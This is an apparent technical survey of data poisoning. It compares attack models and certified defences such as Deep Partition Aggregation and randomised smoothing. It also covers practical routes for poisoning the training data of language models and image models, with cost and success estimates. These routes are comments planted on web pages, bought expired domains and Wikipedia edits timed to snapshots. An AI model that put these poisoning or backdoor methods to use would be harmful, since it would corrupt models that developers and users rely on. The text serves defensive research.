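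The same guarantee fails for removal. Ben-David and colleagues start with a class of distributions that cannot be learned from any finite sample, and add to each distribution a value that encodes which distribution it is. If this value has probability 1%, it will almost certainly appear among 1,000 samples, and the learner can use it to identify the distribution. An attacker who removes 1% of the data can erase the value, which leaves the learner with the original class. The example of the mean hidden in a repeated value works the same way.

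This is consistent with the comparison theorems, in which removal is the weakest of the three attacks. After the attacker has erased the special value, a defender could still use a few samples to choose between two candidate distributions that are far apart, but the learner has to pick one distribution from infinitely many, and no finite number of samples is enough for that. Ben-David and colleagues also proved that, for this kind of learning, a class that remains learnable under removal remains learnable when the attacker can add samples as well.

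Their classes are artificial. For normal distributions, the attack models differ less, and the difference concerns computing time. If the attacker can replace samples, filtering has an error of order η√log(1/η). Diakonikolas and colleagues found an efficient method with an error of order η for an attacker who can only add samples, even one who sees the genuine ones first.

Filtering can miss fake samples because it checks one direction at a time, but a genuine sample rarely lies far out in many perpendicular directions at once. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore check a group of directions together, which confines the fakes' influence to a few dimensions, where a slow but more accurate method is practical. The resulting error in total variation distance is about 0.71η, and no method can do better than about 0.5η.

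This probably cannot be extended to attackers who also remove samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a proof that, against such attackers, any statistical query algorithm with an error much below η√log(1/η) would need an impractically large number of queries. A statistical query algorithm uses the data only to estimate averages, as most known robust methods do. The proof does not rule out an efficient algorithm of another kind.

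### Nasty noise compared with malicious noise

In classification, malicious noise removes genuine examples at random, while under nasty noise the attacker chooses which ones to remove. Blanc and colleagues (2025) compared the two models for learners that run in polynomial time. They found that how much this difference matters depends on whether the learner must handle every distribution of inputs or only one that it knows.

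If the learner has to cope with every distribution, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent. The core of the reason is visible in the oblivious case. Suppose the attacker turns the distribution D of labelled examples into D′, at total variation distance η. The two distributions share a common part with weight 1 − η. One can regard this common part as the genuine distribution and the rest of D′ as malicious noise at rate η. A learner that tolerates this noise under any distribution has some small error ε on the common part. At worst, it is wrong on everything the attacker took away, so its error on D is at most

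(1 − η)ε + η

When η = 0.10, the lowest possible error under malicious noise is 11.1%. Putting that into the formula gives 20%, which is exactly the lowest possible error under nasty noise. The theorem of Blanc and colleagues has the same formula with an extra factor of 1.01. Its proof is much longer because an attacker under nasty noise sees the sample before corrupting it.

This argument fails for a learner that relies on a known distribution, because the common part may look quite different from that distribution. Blanc and colleagues proved that the gap can then be arbitrarily large. For any ratio r, there is a classification problem with uniformly distributed inputs that an efficient learner can solve to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η. Under nasty noise at a rate of only η/r, no efficient learner gets even 51% of the labels right, when guessing would get 50%. The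 proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

The learner in this proof uses contradictions. Under malicious noise, the attacker cannot choose to remove a particular genuine example, but can add a copy with the wrong label. If the same input then appears with both labels, the learner can tell that at least one of them is fake. Under nasty noise, the attacker can also remove the genuine example, which leaves no contradiction.

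Many learners do not use such clues. Blanc and colleagues say that a learner ignores contradictory examples if adding both (x, +1) and (x, −1) to the data never changes its output. They proved that any such efficient learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. Under the same cryptographic assumption, this factor of two is the best possible. The large gap therefore affects only learners that exploit contradictions, and the known example is one that Blanc and colleagues built to demonstrate the gap.

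### What seeing the sample is worth

Blanc and Valiant proved that a defender can cancel an adaptive attacker's advantage by taking a much larger sample, of order n⁴, and using only a random part of it. They also showed that the defender sometimes needs a larger sample.

In one example, a distribution is uniform over an unknown subset of m values, and the task is to estimate the subset's size to within a constant factor. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about √m samples against an oblivious attacker who removes data, and about m samples against an adaptive one.

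The natural way to tell a smaller set of equally likely values from a larger one is to count repeats in a sample. Among 3,000 draws from 250,000 values, about 18 pairs match. With a million values, only four or five do. An attacker who sees the sample can delete one member of each of 14 pairs, less than 0.5% of the data, and make 250,000 values look like a million. An oblivious attacker has to choose which values to remove in advance, without knowing which will repeat. This never makes repeats rarer, and makes them more common by a factor of at most 1 + η.

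Canonne and colleagues found another gap in a more familiar problem. The data are normal in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, and the defender has to decide whether the mean is zero or at least α away from zero. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the required sample sizes are

no attack: √d/α²

adaptive: max( √d/α², dη²/α⁴ )

oblivious: max( √d/α², dη³/α⁴, min( d^(2/3)η^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dη/α² ) )

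With a million dimensions, α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, these come to 100,000, 1,000,000 and 215,000 samples. Letting the attacker see the sample therefore increases the data the defender needs almost fivefold.

A simple version of the test shows that the attacker's advantage comes from seeing the sample before choosing a fake. The defender computes the squared length of the sample mean, which is larger when the true mean is not zero. With 300,000 clean samples and a true mean of zero, chance alone makes the squared length about 3.33. A true mean at distance 0.1 from zero adds 0.01. An attacker who has seen the sample can add 0.012 with one fake placed in the direction of the sample mean, at distance 1,000 from the origin, which is an ordinary distance for a clean sample. A fake at the same distance in a direction fixed beforehand would change the squared length by only about 0.00002.

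Canonne and colleagues showed that an adaptive attacker who can only add samples makes the problem just as hard as one who can also choose which genuine samples to remove. The gap between their adaptive and oblivious models therefore does not come from that choice, even though genuine samples are removed at random in the oblivious model.

The gap depends on unlimited computing time, because the test that needs only 215,000 samples uses a filtering step too slow to run in practice. Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that every efficient test needs as many samples against an oblivious attacker as against an adaptive one, and they provide an efficient test that achieves this number. If this holds, keeping the data secret from the attacker would not reduce the number of samples an efficient test needs.

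All of this is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's equivalence, which allows a polynomial increase in sample size. They note that, for suitable parameters, a mean test that needs n samples against an oblivious attacker needs about n^(4/3) against an adaptive one, well below n⁴. Estimating a normal mean, rather than testing it, requires on the order of d/α² samples against either attacker.

For two known distributions, Vallinayagam and colleagues found that an adaptive attacker, who sees the sample, does no more harm with budget η than an oblivious attacker does with the slightly larger budget (1 + s)η, up to a constant factor in the sample size. Near one of the jumps, even a slightly larger budget can do much more harm.

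These cases differ in how the defender uses the data. The clipped likelihood ratio test scores each sample and adds up the scores, so a fake has the same effect whatever the other samples are. Repeats and the squared length of the mean depend on how pairs of samples relate, and an attacker who has seen the sample can choose a fake to fit it. A 2022 theorem by Blanc and colleagues supports this reading by showing that unmodified statistical query algorithms, which use only averages, behave almost the same against adaptive and oblivious attackers.

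Blanc and Valiant's bound gives no guarantee if the attacker can change a sample to infinitely many values. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) proved in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* that the equivalence between oblivious and adaptive attackers can then fail completely. They found a class of distributions that remains learnable when an oblivious attacker adds samples, but not when an adaptive attacker does.

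The attacker that Lechner and colleagues constructed reverses a removal attack. Suppose that deleting certain points from a sample of distribution A would make it look like a sample of distribution B. The attacker starts with a sample of B and adds the points that would have been deleted. Those points depend on the sample, so an attacker who must choose them before seeing it cannot do the same. Lechner and colleagues showed that a single attacker of this kind defeats every learner for the class, without knowing the true distribution. They describe their problem as somewhat contrived, unlike the natural one that Canonne and colleagues studied, where the gap is only polynomial.

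## Guarantees that hold against each attack model

A certificate proves that a prediction or an accuracy level holds under every attack that a stated attack model allows. The guarantees for medians and filters limit the error of an estimate and depend on an assumption about the genuine data. Most certificates instead apply to one prediction from one actual dataset, and they hold wherever the data came from, but only against attacks within the stated model. For example, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a classifier that still labels half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly when an attacker changes any 392 training labels. Every part of this classifier uses features learned from the same images, so the proof no longer applies if an attacker alters even one image.

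### Splitting the data and counting votes

Deep Partition Aggregation, or DPA, has four steps:

1. Choose a number of parts, k, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns each sample into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide this number by k. The remainder determines which part the sample goes into.
3. Train a separate model on each part.
4. To classify a new item, let each model vote and return the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

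Adding or deleting a sample changes only one part of the training data, so it changes at most one vote. This holds only if training is exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each part and fix the random seed.

A model that switches from the winning class to a rival reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner c has n_c votes and a rival c′ has n_c′, the rival cannot overtake it after ρ additions and deletions, in any mixture, as long as

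ρ ≤ (n_c − n_c′ − t)/2

where t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise. The certificate is the largest whole number ρ that satisfies this for every rival.

Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, 33 for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 3 for "horse". The lead is 19, so the certificate is 9. If nine votes switch from cat to dog, cat still wins by 24 to 23, but a tenth switch puts dog ahead. Even a unanimous vote would only give a certificate of 25, half the number of models.

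The proof also lets a user who has only the received data conclude that the genuine data would have led to the same prediction, provided the attacker made at most nine changes. The prediction may still be wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test items that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the same reasoning covers backdoors, unless the trigger alone would fool models trained on clean data.

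### What one replacement costs

An attacker who replaces a sample can change two votes, because removing the genuine sample affects one part and the fake may go into another. The attacker can choose that part, since it depends on the sum of the fake's pixel values, which anyone can compute. The certificate of nine in the cat example therefore covers only four replacements.

With a different split, it would cover nine. If a sample's row number in the dataset determines its part, and each fake takes the row of the sample it replaces, one replacement changes only one part. But this split gives no protection against deletion, because deleting the first row moves every later sample up by one and into a different part.

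Levine and Feizi use a similar idea in SS-DPA, their defence against label flipping. They sort the images without looking at the labels and deal them out to the parts in that order. A label flip doesn't change the order, so it affects only one part. Since the attacker can change only labels, all the models can share features learned from all the images, without their labels.

The table gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%. The training times are for a single graphics processor and exclude the time SS-DPA takes to learn the shared features.

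| Defence | Data | Models | Accuracy without attack | Certified changes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 additions or deletions | 6.6 hours |
| DPA | MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 additions or deletions | 13.5 hours |
| DPA | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 additions or deletions | 1.2 hours |
| DPA | CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 additions or deletions | 2.4 hours |
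| SS-DPA | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 90.9% | 25 label flips | 0.8 hours |
| SS-DPA | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 label flips | 5.5 hours |

Splitting the training data among more models makes larger certificates possible, but it leaves each model less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models in Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) from 50 to 250 lowered the average accuracy of individual models from 56% to 35%, and the certificate shrank.

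Limiting how much an attacker can distort each sample does not strengthen DPA's guarantee, which is stated in terms of the number of changed samples, regardless of how much each one changes. If an attacker can shift every image by 8/255, as in unlearnable examples, every partition of the training data changes and DPA provides no guarantee.

### Larger certificates from fewer assumptions about each vote

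Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, split the data into kd small parts and use each part to train d of the kd models. Each model trains on about 1/k of the data, and adding or deleting a sample affects the votes of d models.

The share of affected votes is the same as in DPA, but the defender can account for how the models that share a part vote. Suppose d is 4, and the four models that use a certain part vote cat, cat, horse and dog. If a fake sample in that part makes all four vote dog, cat's lead over dog falls by 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 5. In DPA, changing four separate votes could reduce the lead by 8. The certificate assumes that the attacker picks the parts where the lead would fall most.

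On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy at ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. This took 1,600 models instead of 50. The largest gain Wang and colleagues report is 4.77 percentage points, on German traffic signs.

All these figures are calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget against each test item separately, so they can understate the protection against damage across the test set. If one fake can change either of two predictions but not both, the item-by-item count certifies 0%, even though the attacker can change at most half the predictions. The difference may be small in practice. For DPA on CIFAR-10 with one added or deleted sample, Wang and colleagues calculated 67.9% item by item and 68.8% for the test set as a whole.

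DPA also assumes that a single sample can switch a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many label flips it takes to switch each vote, then search for the set of votes that changes the ensemble's prediction with the fewest flips. Suppose seven of nine models vote cat and two vote dog, so the attacker has to switch three votes. DPA alone certifies the prediction against two flips. If each switch takes at least 30 flips, the attacker needs at least 90, and the certificate rises to 89.

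Mohgaonkar and colleagues count the label flips exactly by using an equivalence between extremely wide neural networks and kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a test item and each training sample. In the simplest version, with two classes and strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model simple), each training label is weighted in proportion to this similarity. The worst attack flips the labels that contribute most to the prediction, one after another, until the result changes. The count is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

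On CIFAR-10, ten strongly regularised models gave a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. With weak regularisation, more models helped. Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 with 1,000 models built differently, so the new result is mainly evidence that a large number of models is not always necessary.

### Random subsets and six attack models

Another approach trains each model on a random subset of the data. Chen and colleagues analysed such defences for six kinds of attacker, who may:

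- only insert samples
- only delete samples
- only modify samples, which here means replacing them
- insert and modify
- delete and modify
- do all three

In the simplest sampling scheme, each sample enters a subset with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that a subset contains none of ρ given samples is then (1 − p)^ρ. The certificate holds even in the worst case for all the other subsets.

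Deleting samples removes the models trained on subsets that contained them, and in the worst case all of these had voted for the winner. Inserting samples adds models trained on subsets that contain fakes, and in the worst case all of these vote for the rival. Replacing samples has both effects. The table gives the lead the winner needs, as a share of all votes, and the certified size when p = 0.02 and the lead is 0.40.

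| Attacker may | Lead required | Certified size |
|---|---|---|
| only delete | 1 − (1 − p)^ρ | 25 |
| only insert | (1 − p)^(−ρ) − 1 | 16 |
| modify, with or without inserting or deleting | 2 − 2(1 − p)^ρ | 11 |

The certified size therefore more than doubles if the attacker is known to only delete samples. The paper's condition for this case gives a probability as 1, but it must be 0 because a subset of the remaining data cannot contain a fake sample. In this example, ruling out only insertion or only deletion does not increase the certified size if the attacker can still modify samples.

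These sizes apply to a classifier trained on clean data that an attacker might later corrupt. A defender whose training data may already contain fakes has to work from the received data back to the clean data. If the attacker could only insert samples, getting back to the clean data means deleting the fakes, so the formula for deletion applies and the certificate is 25.

Knowing that some samples are clean also helps, as it did in the two-coin game. Chen and colleagues add these samples to every subset, and in all their experiments certified accuracy rose with the number of known clean samples.

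The defender cannot train a model on every possible subset, so Chen and colleagues estimated the vote shares from 1,000 models for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10. The certificate for each test item therefore has a probability of at most 0.1% of being wrong. Wang and colleagues object that such errors accumulate when a service makes an unlimited number of predictions. They also report that, at ten changes on CIFAR-10, DPA certifies over 46% of test images and random selection certifies less than 40%. But some of the random selection certificates cover a more general attack model.

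### Adding noise against small changes

Unlike these methods, randomised smoothing gives a stronger guarantee when the attacker can change each sample only slightly, because it adds random noise to the training data. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the altered and original samples are hard to tell apart once the noise is added.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines noise with random subsets. Its attack model separately limits the number of altered samples and the size of the change to each input, each label and the test item, where an attacker might place a trigger. It does not allow samples to be inserted or deleted.

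The calculation is simplest when the attacker alters only training inputs and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. If a subset contains s altered samples, each moved by at most ε in ℓ₂ norm, the total variation distance between its noisy clean and noisy altered versions is at most

2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Averaging this over the random number s gives an upper limit on how much any class's share of the votes can change.

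Suppose an attacker alters 100 of 10,000 samples by up to 0.5, the noise has σ = 0.5, and each model trains on 100 random draws from the data.

| Defence | Largest change in a vote share | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets without noise | 0.63 | 1.27 |
| Noise on the whole dataset | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Random subsets with noise | 0.29 | 0.58 |

A lead cannot exceed 1, so by this calculation only the combination of random subsets and noise can certify anything. Random subsets usually contain few altered samples, and the noise masks much of the change in those that remain. Rose and Oprea also use several distance measures other than total variation, which can give larger certificates.

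The combination was tested against a backdoor attacker who could change training and test images by up to 1 in ℓ₂ norm, which for MNIST is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 9/255. On the task of telling ones from sevens, certified accuracy was still above 45% when the attacker could alter 2% of the training set. The certified accuracy of RAB, an earlier method that adds noise to the whole dataset, had already fallen to a trivial level at 0.5%.

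The advantage of adding noise disappears quickly as ε grows. On the full MNIST dataset, noise increased the certified number of altered samples considerably at ε = 1, but hardly at all at ε = 2. A larger ε requires more noise, which makes the images harder to learn from. Adding noise to the labels was especially damaging, and gave better results than random subsets alone only in tasks with two classes.

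### Bounds carried through each training step

Some methods certify an ordinary training run instead of a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each parameter that contains every value it could take under any allowed attack, and updates these ranges after each training step. If every model within the final ranges makes the same prediction, no allowed attack can change that prediction. The method covers removal, addition, bounded changes and the arbitrary replacement of a few samples.

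The ranges can be much too wide. Take the 60 zeros and 40 ones again, with an attacker who may replace ten of them by any values between 0 and 1. The mean of the received data then lies between 0.30 and 0.50. Suppose the learner starts with an estimate of 0 and moves halfway towards this mean at each step. The simplest version of the method, which uses interval arithmetic, gives these ranges:

| Step | Values the attacker can really cause | Calculated range |
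|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 to 0.250 | 0.150 to 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.225 to 0.375 | 0.175 to 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.263 to 0.438 | 0.113 to 0.588 |
| 4 | 0.281 to 0.469 | −0.031 to 0.781 |

The calculated range grows because interval arithmetic treats the current estimate and the size of the next move as unrelated, so it combines the lowest possible estimate with a move that only the highest estimate could cause. After ten steps, the calculated range is more than 11 wide, while the true range is about 0.2 wide. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report the same problem with neural networks, where the bounds become useless after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

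*MIBP-Cert* (2024) instead finds the parameter ranges with an optimisation program that accounts for such connections. This gives higher certified accuracy, especially for larger changes. But each program covers only one training step, so connections between parameters can still be lost from one step to the next.

Abstract Gradient Training and MIBP-Cert are sound, which means that everything they certify is true. They are also incomplete, so they can fail to certify a guarantee that does hold. If they certify nothing, the model may be vulnerable or the bounds may be too loose.

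### Solving for the worst attack exactly

Sosnin and colleagues give a sound and complete method in the 2026 paper that defined the bounded model with separate limits for inputs and labels. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, for either bounded changes or arbitrary replacement. The solver searches for damaging attacks and proves upper limits on the damage any attack can do. When the most damaging attack it has found reaches the proven limit, that attack is the worst possible and the certificate is exact.

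The experiments used linear models and three small datasets of 80, 100 and 320 training samples. On the 100-sample dataset, the solver proved within its one-hour limit that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. If the solver runs out of time, its bound is still a valid certificate but may not be the largest possible.

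Earlier methods that bound the parameters step by step certified 0% accuracy on all three datasets. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those in the earlier studies. Their method also finds attacks that might be hard to guess. In one experiment, the attacker could change 50 of the 320 numerical labels by up to 0.5, and the optimal attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

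The guarantee applies to a single training run with fixed initial parameters and a fixed order of samples. A fake sample must take the same position in that order as the sample it replaces, so one replacement counts as one change, as it does when the data is split by row number.

### The price of a guarantee

Partition defences lose accuracy because each model learns from little data. On CIFAR-10, DPA with 50 models reaches 70% accuracy, compared with about 95% for an undefended ResNet-18, although part of the difference comes from using a different type of network. SS-DPA avoids most of this loss, but only by assuming that the images are uncorrupted.

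These defences also have to run every model for each prediction. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies splitting and voting to language models, where most of the extra computation comes from running the models and little from training them. Its vote reduced the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

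The largest certified sizes from 2026 concern attackers who flip labels or make bounded changes:

| Attack model | Method | Data | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | one very wide network, Mohgaonkar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | up to 1,000 flips (2%) |
| Inputs moved by up to 1 in ℓ₂, labels flipped | subsets with noise, Rose and Oprea | MNIST, ones and sevens | up to 3.5% of samples |
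| Label flips, exact worst case | optimisation, Sosnin and colleagues | 100 artificial points | 5 flips (5%) |

The first two sizes are the largest at which certified accuracy was better than trivial, so most test items have much smaller certificates.

These numbers depend more on the attack model than on the year of publication. In 2020, Levine and Feizi certified 95.5% accuracy on the same ones and sevens against an attacker who could flip 5,952 labels (46% of the training set) but could not change the images. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker could add arbitrary images, DPA's certificate for the median test image covered nine additions.

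### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the best learner needs n clean samples to classify a given item accurately, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n additions and deletions in a training set of N samples. If n is 1,000 and N is 50,000, the limit is on the order of 50. With 50 fakes in the data, a random 1,000 samples contain one on average.

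If the conjecture is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Splitting N training samples into parts of size n gives N/n models, and the certificate is half the winner's lead in votes, rounded down. In the cat example, the winner led by 38% of 50 models, or 19 votes, which gave a certificate of nine.

Wang and colleagues proved that the limit holds in some simple tasks. In one, the learner can only memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs. It needs about m samples before a given input is likely to appear. Only about N/m of the N training samples contain that input, so an attacker can relabel them all.

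The paper also gives a more general argument. Suppose two distributions call for different predictions and their total variation distance is D. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/D samples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make one look like the other by changing a share D of the data. This matches the conjecture only if 1/D samples are enough. For two known distributions, the number needed can be as high as 1/D². The proof for normally distributed classes has the same gap, since it gives only a lower bound on n.

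Experiments support the conjecture's practical advice. If DPA is close to optimal, the way to improve it is to find learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues did this with better data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. At similar certified accuracy, DPA then tolerated roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on German traffic signs. They also found that DPA with a nearest-neighbour learner did about as well as nearest-neighbour defences, which had seemed more robust than DPA when low accuracy was acceptable. These experiments cannot rule out a defence that exceeds the conjectured limit.

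Noisy labels are a counterexample to the conjecture as stated. Suppose the training data consist of copies of a single item, each with a 50.5% chance of carrying the correct label and a 49.5% chance of carrying the wrong one. Without an attacker, a learner needs about n = 16,400 copies for the majority label to be correct 90% of the time. With N = 100 million copies, N/n is about 6,100. But the correct label leads by about a million, so an attacker has to flip about 500,000 labels to change the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows as the percentages approach 50, so no constant factor can account for the discrepancy.

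DPA with parts of 16,400 samples would certify only about 2,400 additions and deletions here. With one sample in each part, its vote would be the same as the plain majority, and it would certify about 500,000. The best part size can therefore be far smaller than the number of samples a learner needs to be accurate.

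## Which attack model fits which application

The choice of attack model should start with what an attacker can reach. Outsiders who can only submit new samples are limited to addition, so a certificate against 25 deletions does not help a company whose attackers upload fake samples. Anyone who can access samples already in the dataset may be able to replace, alter or delete them. The attacker's budget depends on what limits further access, such as money, accounts, time or the risk of discovery. The attacker's knowledge depends on how much of the data and the training method is public.

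### Public uploads

Anyone can send emails to a spam filter or rate films on a website, but outsiders normally can't change what other people have submitted, so these attacks work by adding samples. The attackers see little of the training data and have to choose their fake samples before the developer stops collecting it, so the oblivious model usually describes them better than the adaptive one.

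Comments under web articles offer a similar way into the training data of language models, because developers collect most of that data by copying web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would get through. They replaced existing comments with their own text in stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without posting anything on real websites. Only 3.4% of 181,857 pages had comments. Conversion to plain text preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters that developers use to discard poor text. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would get through on about 0.13% of pages.

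At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training data has to try about 190,000 pages. Most attempts fail only because the page has no comments, so the attacker would post closer to 6,300 comments. The estimate relies on one open project's filters, and websites that block automated posting would make the attack harder. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route, because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

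If each sample is a whole page, an attacker's comment changes a sample instead of adding one. Addition is still a good description of the attack, because the page keeps all its genuine text. But some defences split the data by content and take a vote among models trained on the separate parts. The comment might move the page to a different part, and it would then affect two votes, as a replacement does.

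Planted text that reaches the training data may still have little effect on the finished product. Graf and colleagues trained models in which 0.1% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) came from text that favoured one company over a rival. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured that company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Further training on clean conversations reduced the difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

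### Expired domains and timed edits

The largest collections of captioned pictures are too big, and legally too awkward, to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that when the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

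| Dataset | Pictures | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Even a new dataset is exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000.

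An attacker can do harm by replacing very few pictures. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match pictures with text. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to make an indecency filter flag a chosen picture and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Whether this attack counts as replacement or addition depends on which dataset is considered genuine. The attacker has replaced pictures in the dataset that the maintainers first collected. But an expired domain no longer serves any pictures, so a developer who downloads the dataset today would get a smaller dataset even without the attack, and the attacker has only added fakes to it. This smaller dataset is the better baseline for a certificate, because it is what the developer would have received without the attacker.

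The attacker is more restricted than in strong contamination. They can change the pictures but not the captions, which is the reverse of label flipping. As under malicious noise, they also can't choose freely which samples to corrupt, since they can only change pictures on domains that are for sale. But they know the data well, because the list of addresses and captions is public, so they can look for domains whose pictures have useful captions.

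Attackers have much less time on Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and an edit that is online when its article is copied stays in the snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict to within half an hour when a given article would be copied. About a third of the corrections they examined came more than an hour after the edit. From these findings they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Limits on how fast one person can edit would lower these figures considerably. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, so the attack is untested. An attacker who created a new article would be adding a sample, while one who rewrote an existing article would be replacing a sample.

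#### What has changed since

Six of the picture datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if a file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to the most popular download tool to check these hashes and discard any picture that doesn't match. With this option on, an attacker who buys a domain can no longer insert anything. But three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still lack hashes.

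The check makes honest users lose much of the dataset. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, in many cases probably because a website had resized or compressed them. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep such pictures, but an attacker can design a fake that matches the original's fingerprint.

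For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested delaying each snapshot and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. They also looked for signs that anyone had already carried out the domain attack on CC-3M or LAION-400M and found none.

More recent research covers the rest of the web. Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set. That is about half the share they estimate comments could reach.

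### Insiders

Someone with write access to a database can read all the samples, then add, alter, replace or delete them, so strong contamination is the natural model. But many insiders have less access. A contractor who labels pictures can only flip labels, and one who writes training examples can only add bad ones. Strong contamination would exaggerate the threat from either contractor.

Hashes offer little protection against an insider, because someone who can change a sample may be able to change its hash too. Carlini and colleagues assume that the people who maintain a dataset are honest. When the attacker is an insider, the budget depends on how many changes the insider can make before anyone compares the data with a copy that the insider can't access.

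### People who alter their own pictures

An artist who protects pictures before publishing them modifies each one within a distortion limit. The attack budget also includes the share of the relevant pictures that the artist controls, because unprotected copies weaken the protection. The artist knows these pictures but knows little about how a developer will process them.

### People who withdraw their data

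Users with a right to deletion can only remove samples, provided that the developer's unlearning method does no damage of its own. Their budget is most naturally counted in people. If someone who has rated 200 films leaves, 200 samples disappear at once, so a certificate against 25 deletions does not cover that person's departure.

Users can also leave a service together and take their data with them, which can make recommendations worse for everyone who stays. This is called a data strike, and it differs from an ordinary boycott, in which people leave their data behind. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated such strikes against film recommendation systems. It concluded that they can be effective and can add to the pressure of a boycott, although organisers face difficult trade-offs.

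The worst-case removal model probably overstates what strikers can do, because each can delete only their own data. A strike's effect depends on who joins as well as how many do. If the strikers are typical users, their departure resembles random deletion, which does little damage when the dataset is large. But if nearly all of them are fans of horror films, the service loses most of its data on horror.

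### Censored sources

A third party can remove data before the developer collects it, and may do so for reasons unrelated to machine learning. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, studied this with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They trained one set on Baidu Baike, which operates under Chinese censorship, and another on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked in mainland China. The two sets linked concepts such as democracy and freedom with very different adjectives, and the differences carried over to programs built on the embeddings.

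Removing samples only approximates the effect of censorship on an encyclopedia. The censored and uncensored encyclopedias have different authors, and the censored one may contain text that promotes official views, which is a form of addition. Some articles are also missing because authors expected censorship and never wrote them, not because anyone deleted them from an original dataset.

A limit on the share of all data that an attacker can corrupt is a poor model of censorship. A censor may remove everything an encyclopedia contains about one event by deleting only a thousandth of its text, which makes the event impossible to learn about, much as erasing certain values can make some distributions impossible to learn. A more useful model limits the number of topics that the censor can remove entirely.

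### A count or a share

Whether an attack budget is a percentage or a number of samples matters only when someone applies the same limit to datasets of different sizes. For a single dataset of a million samples, 0.01% and 100 samples are the same budget.

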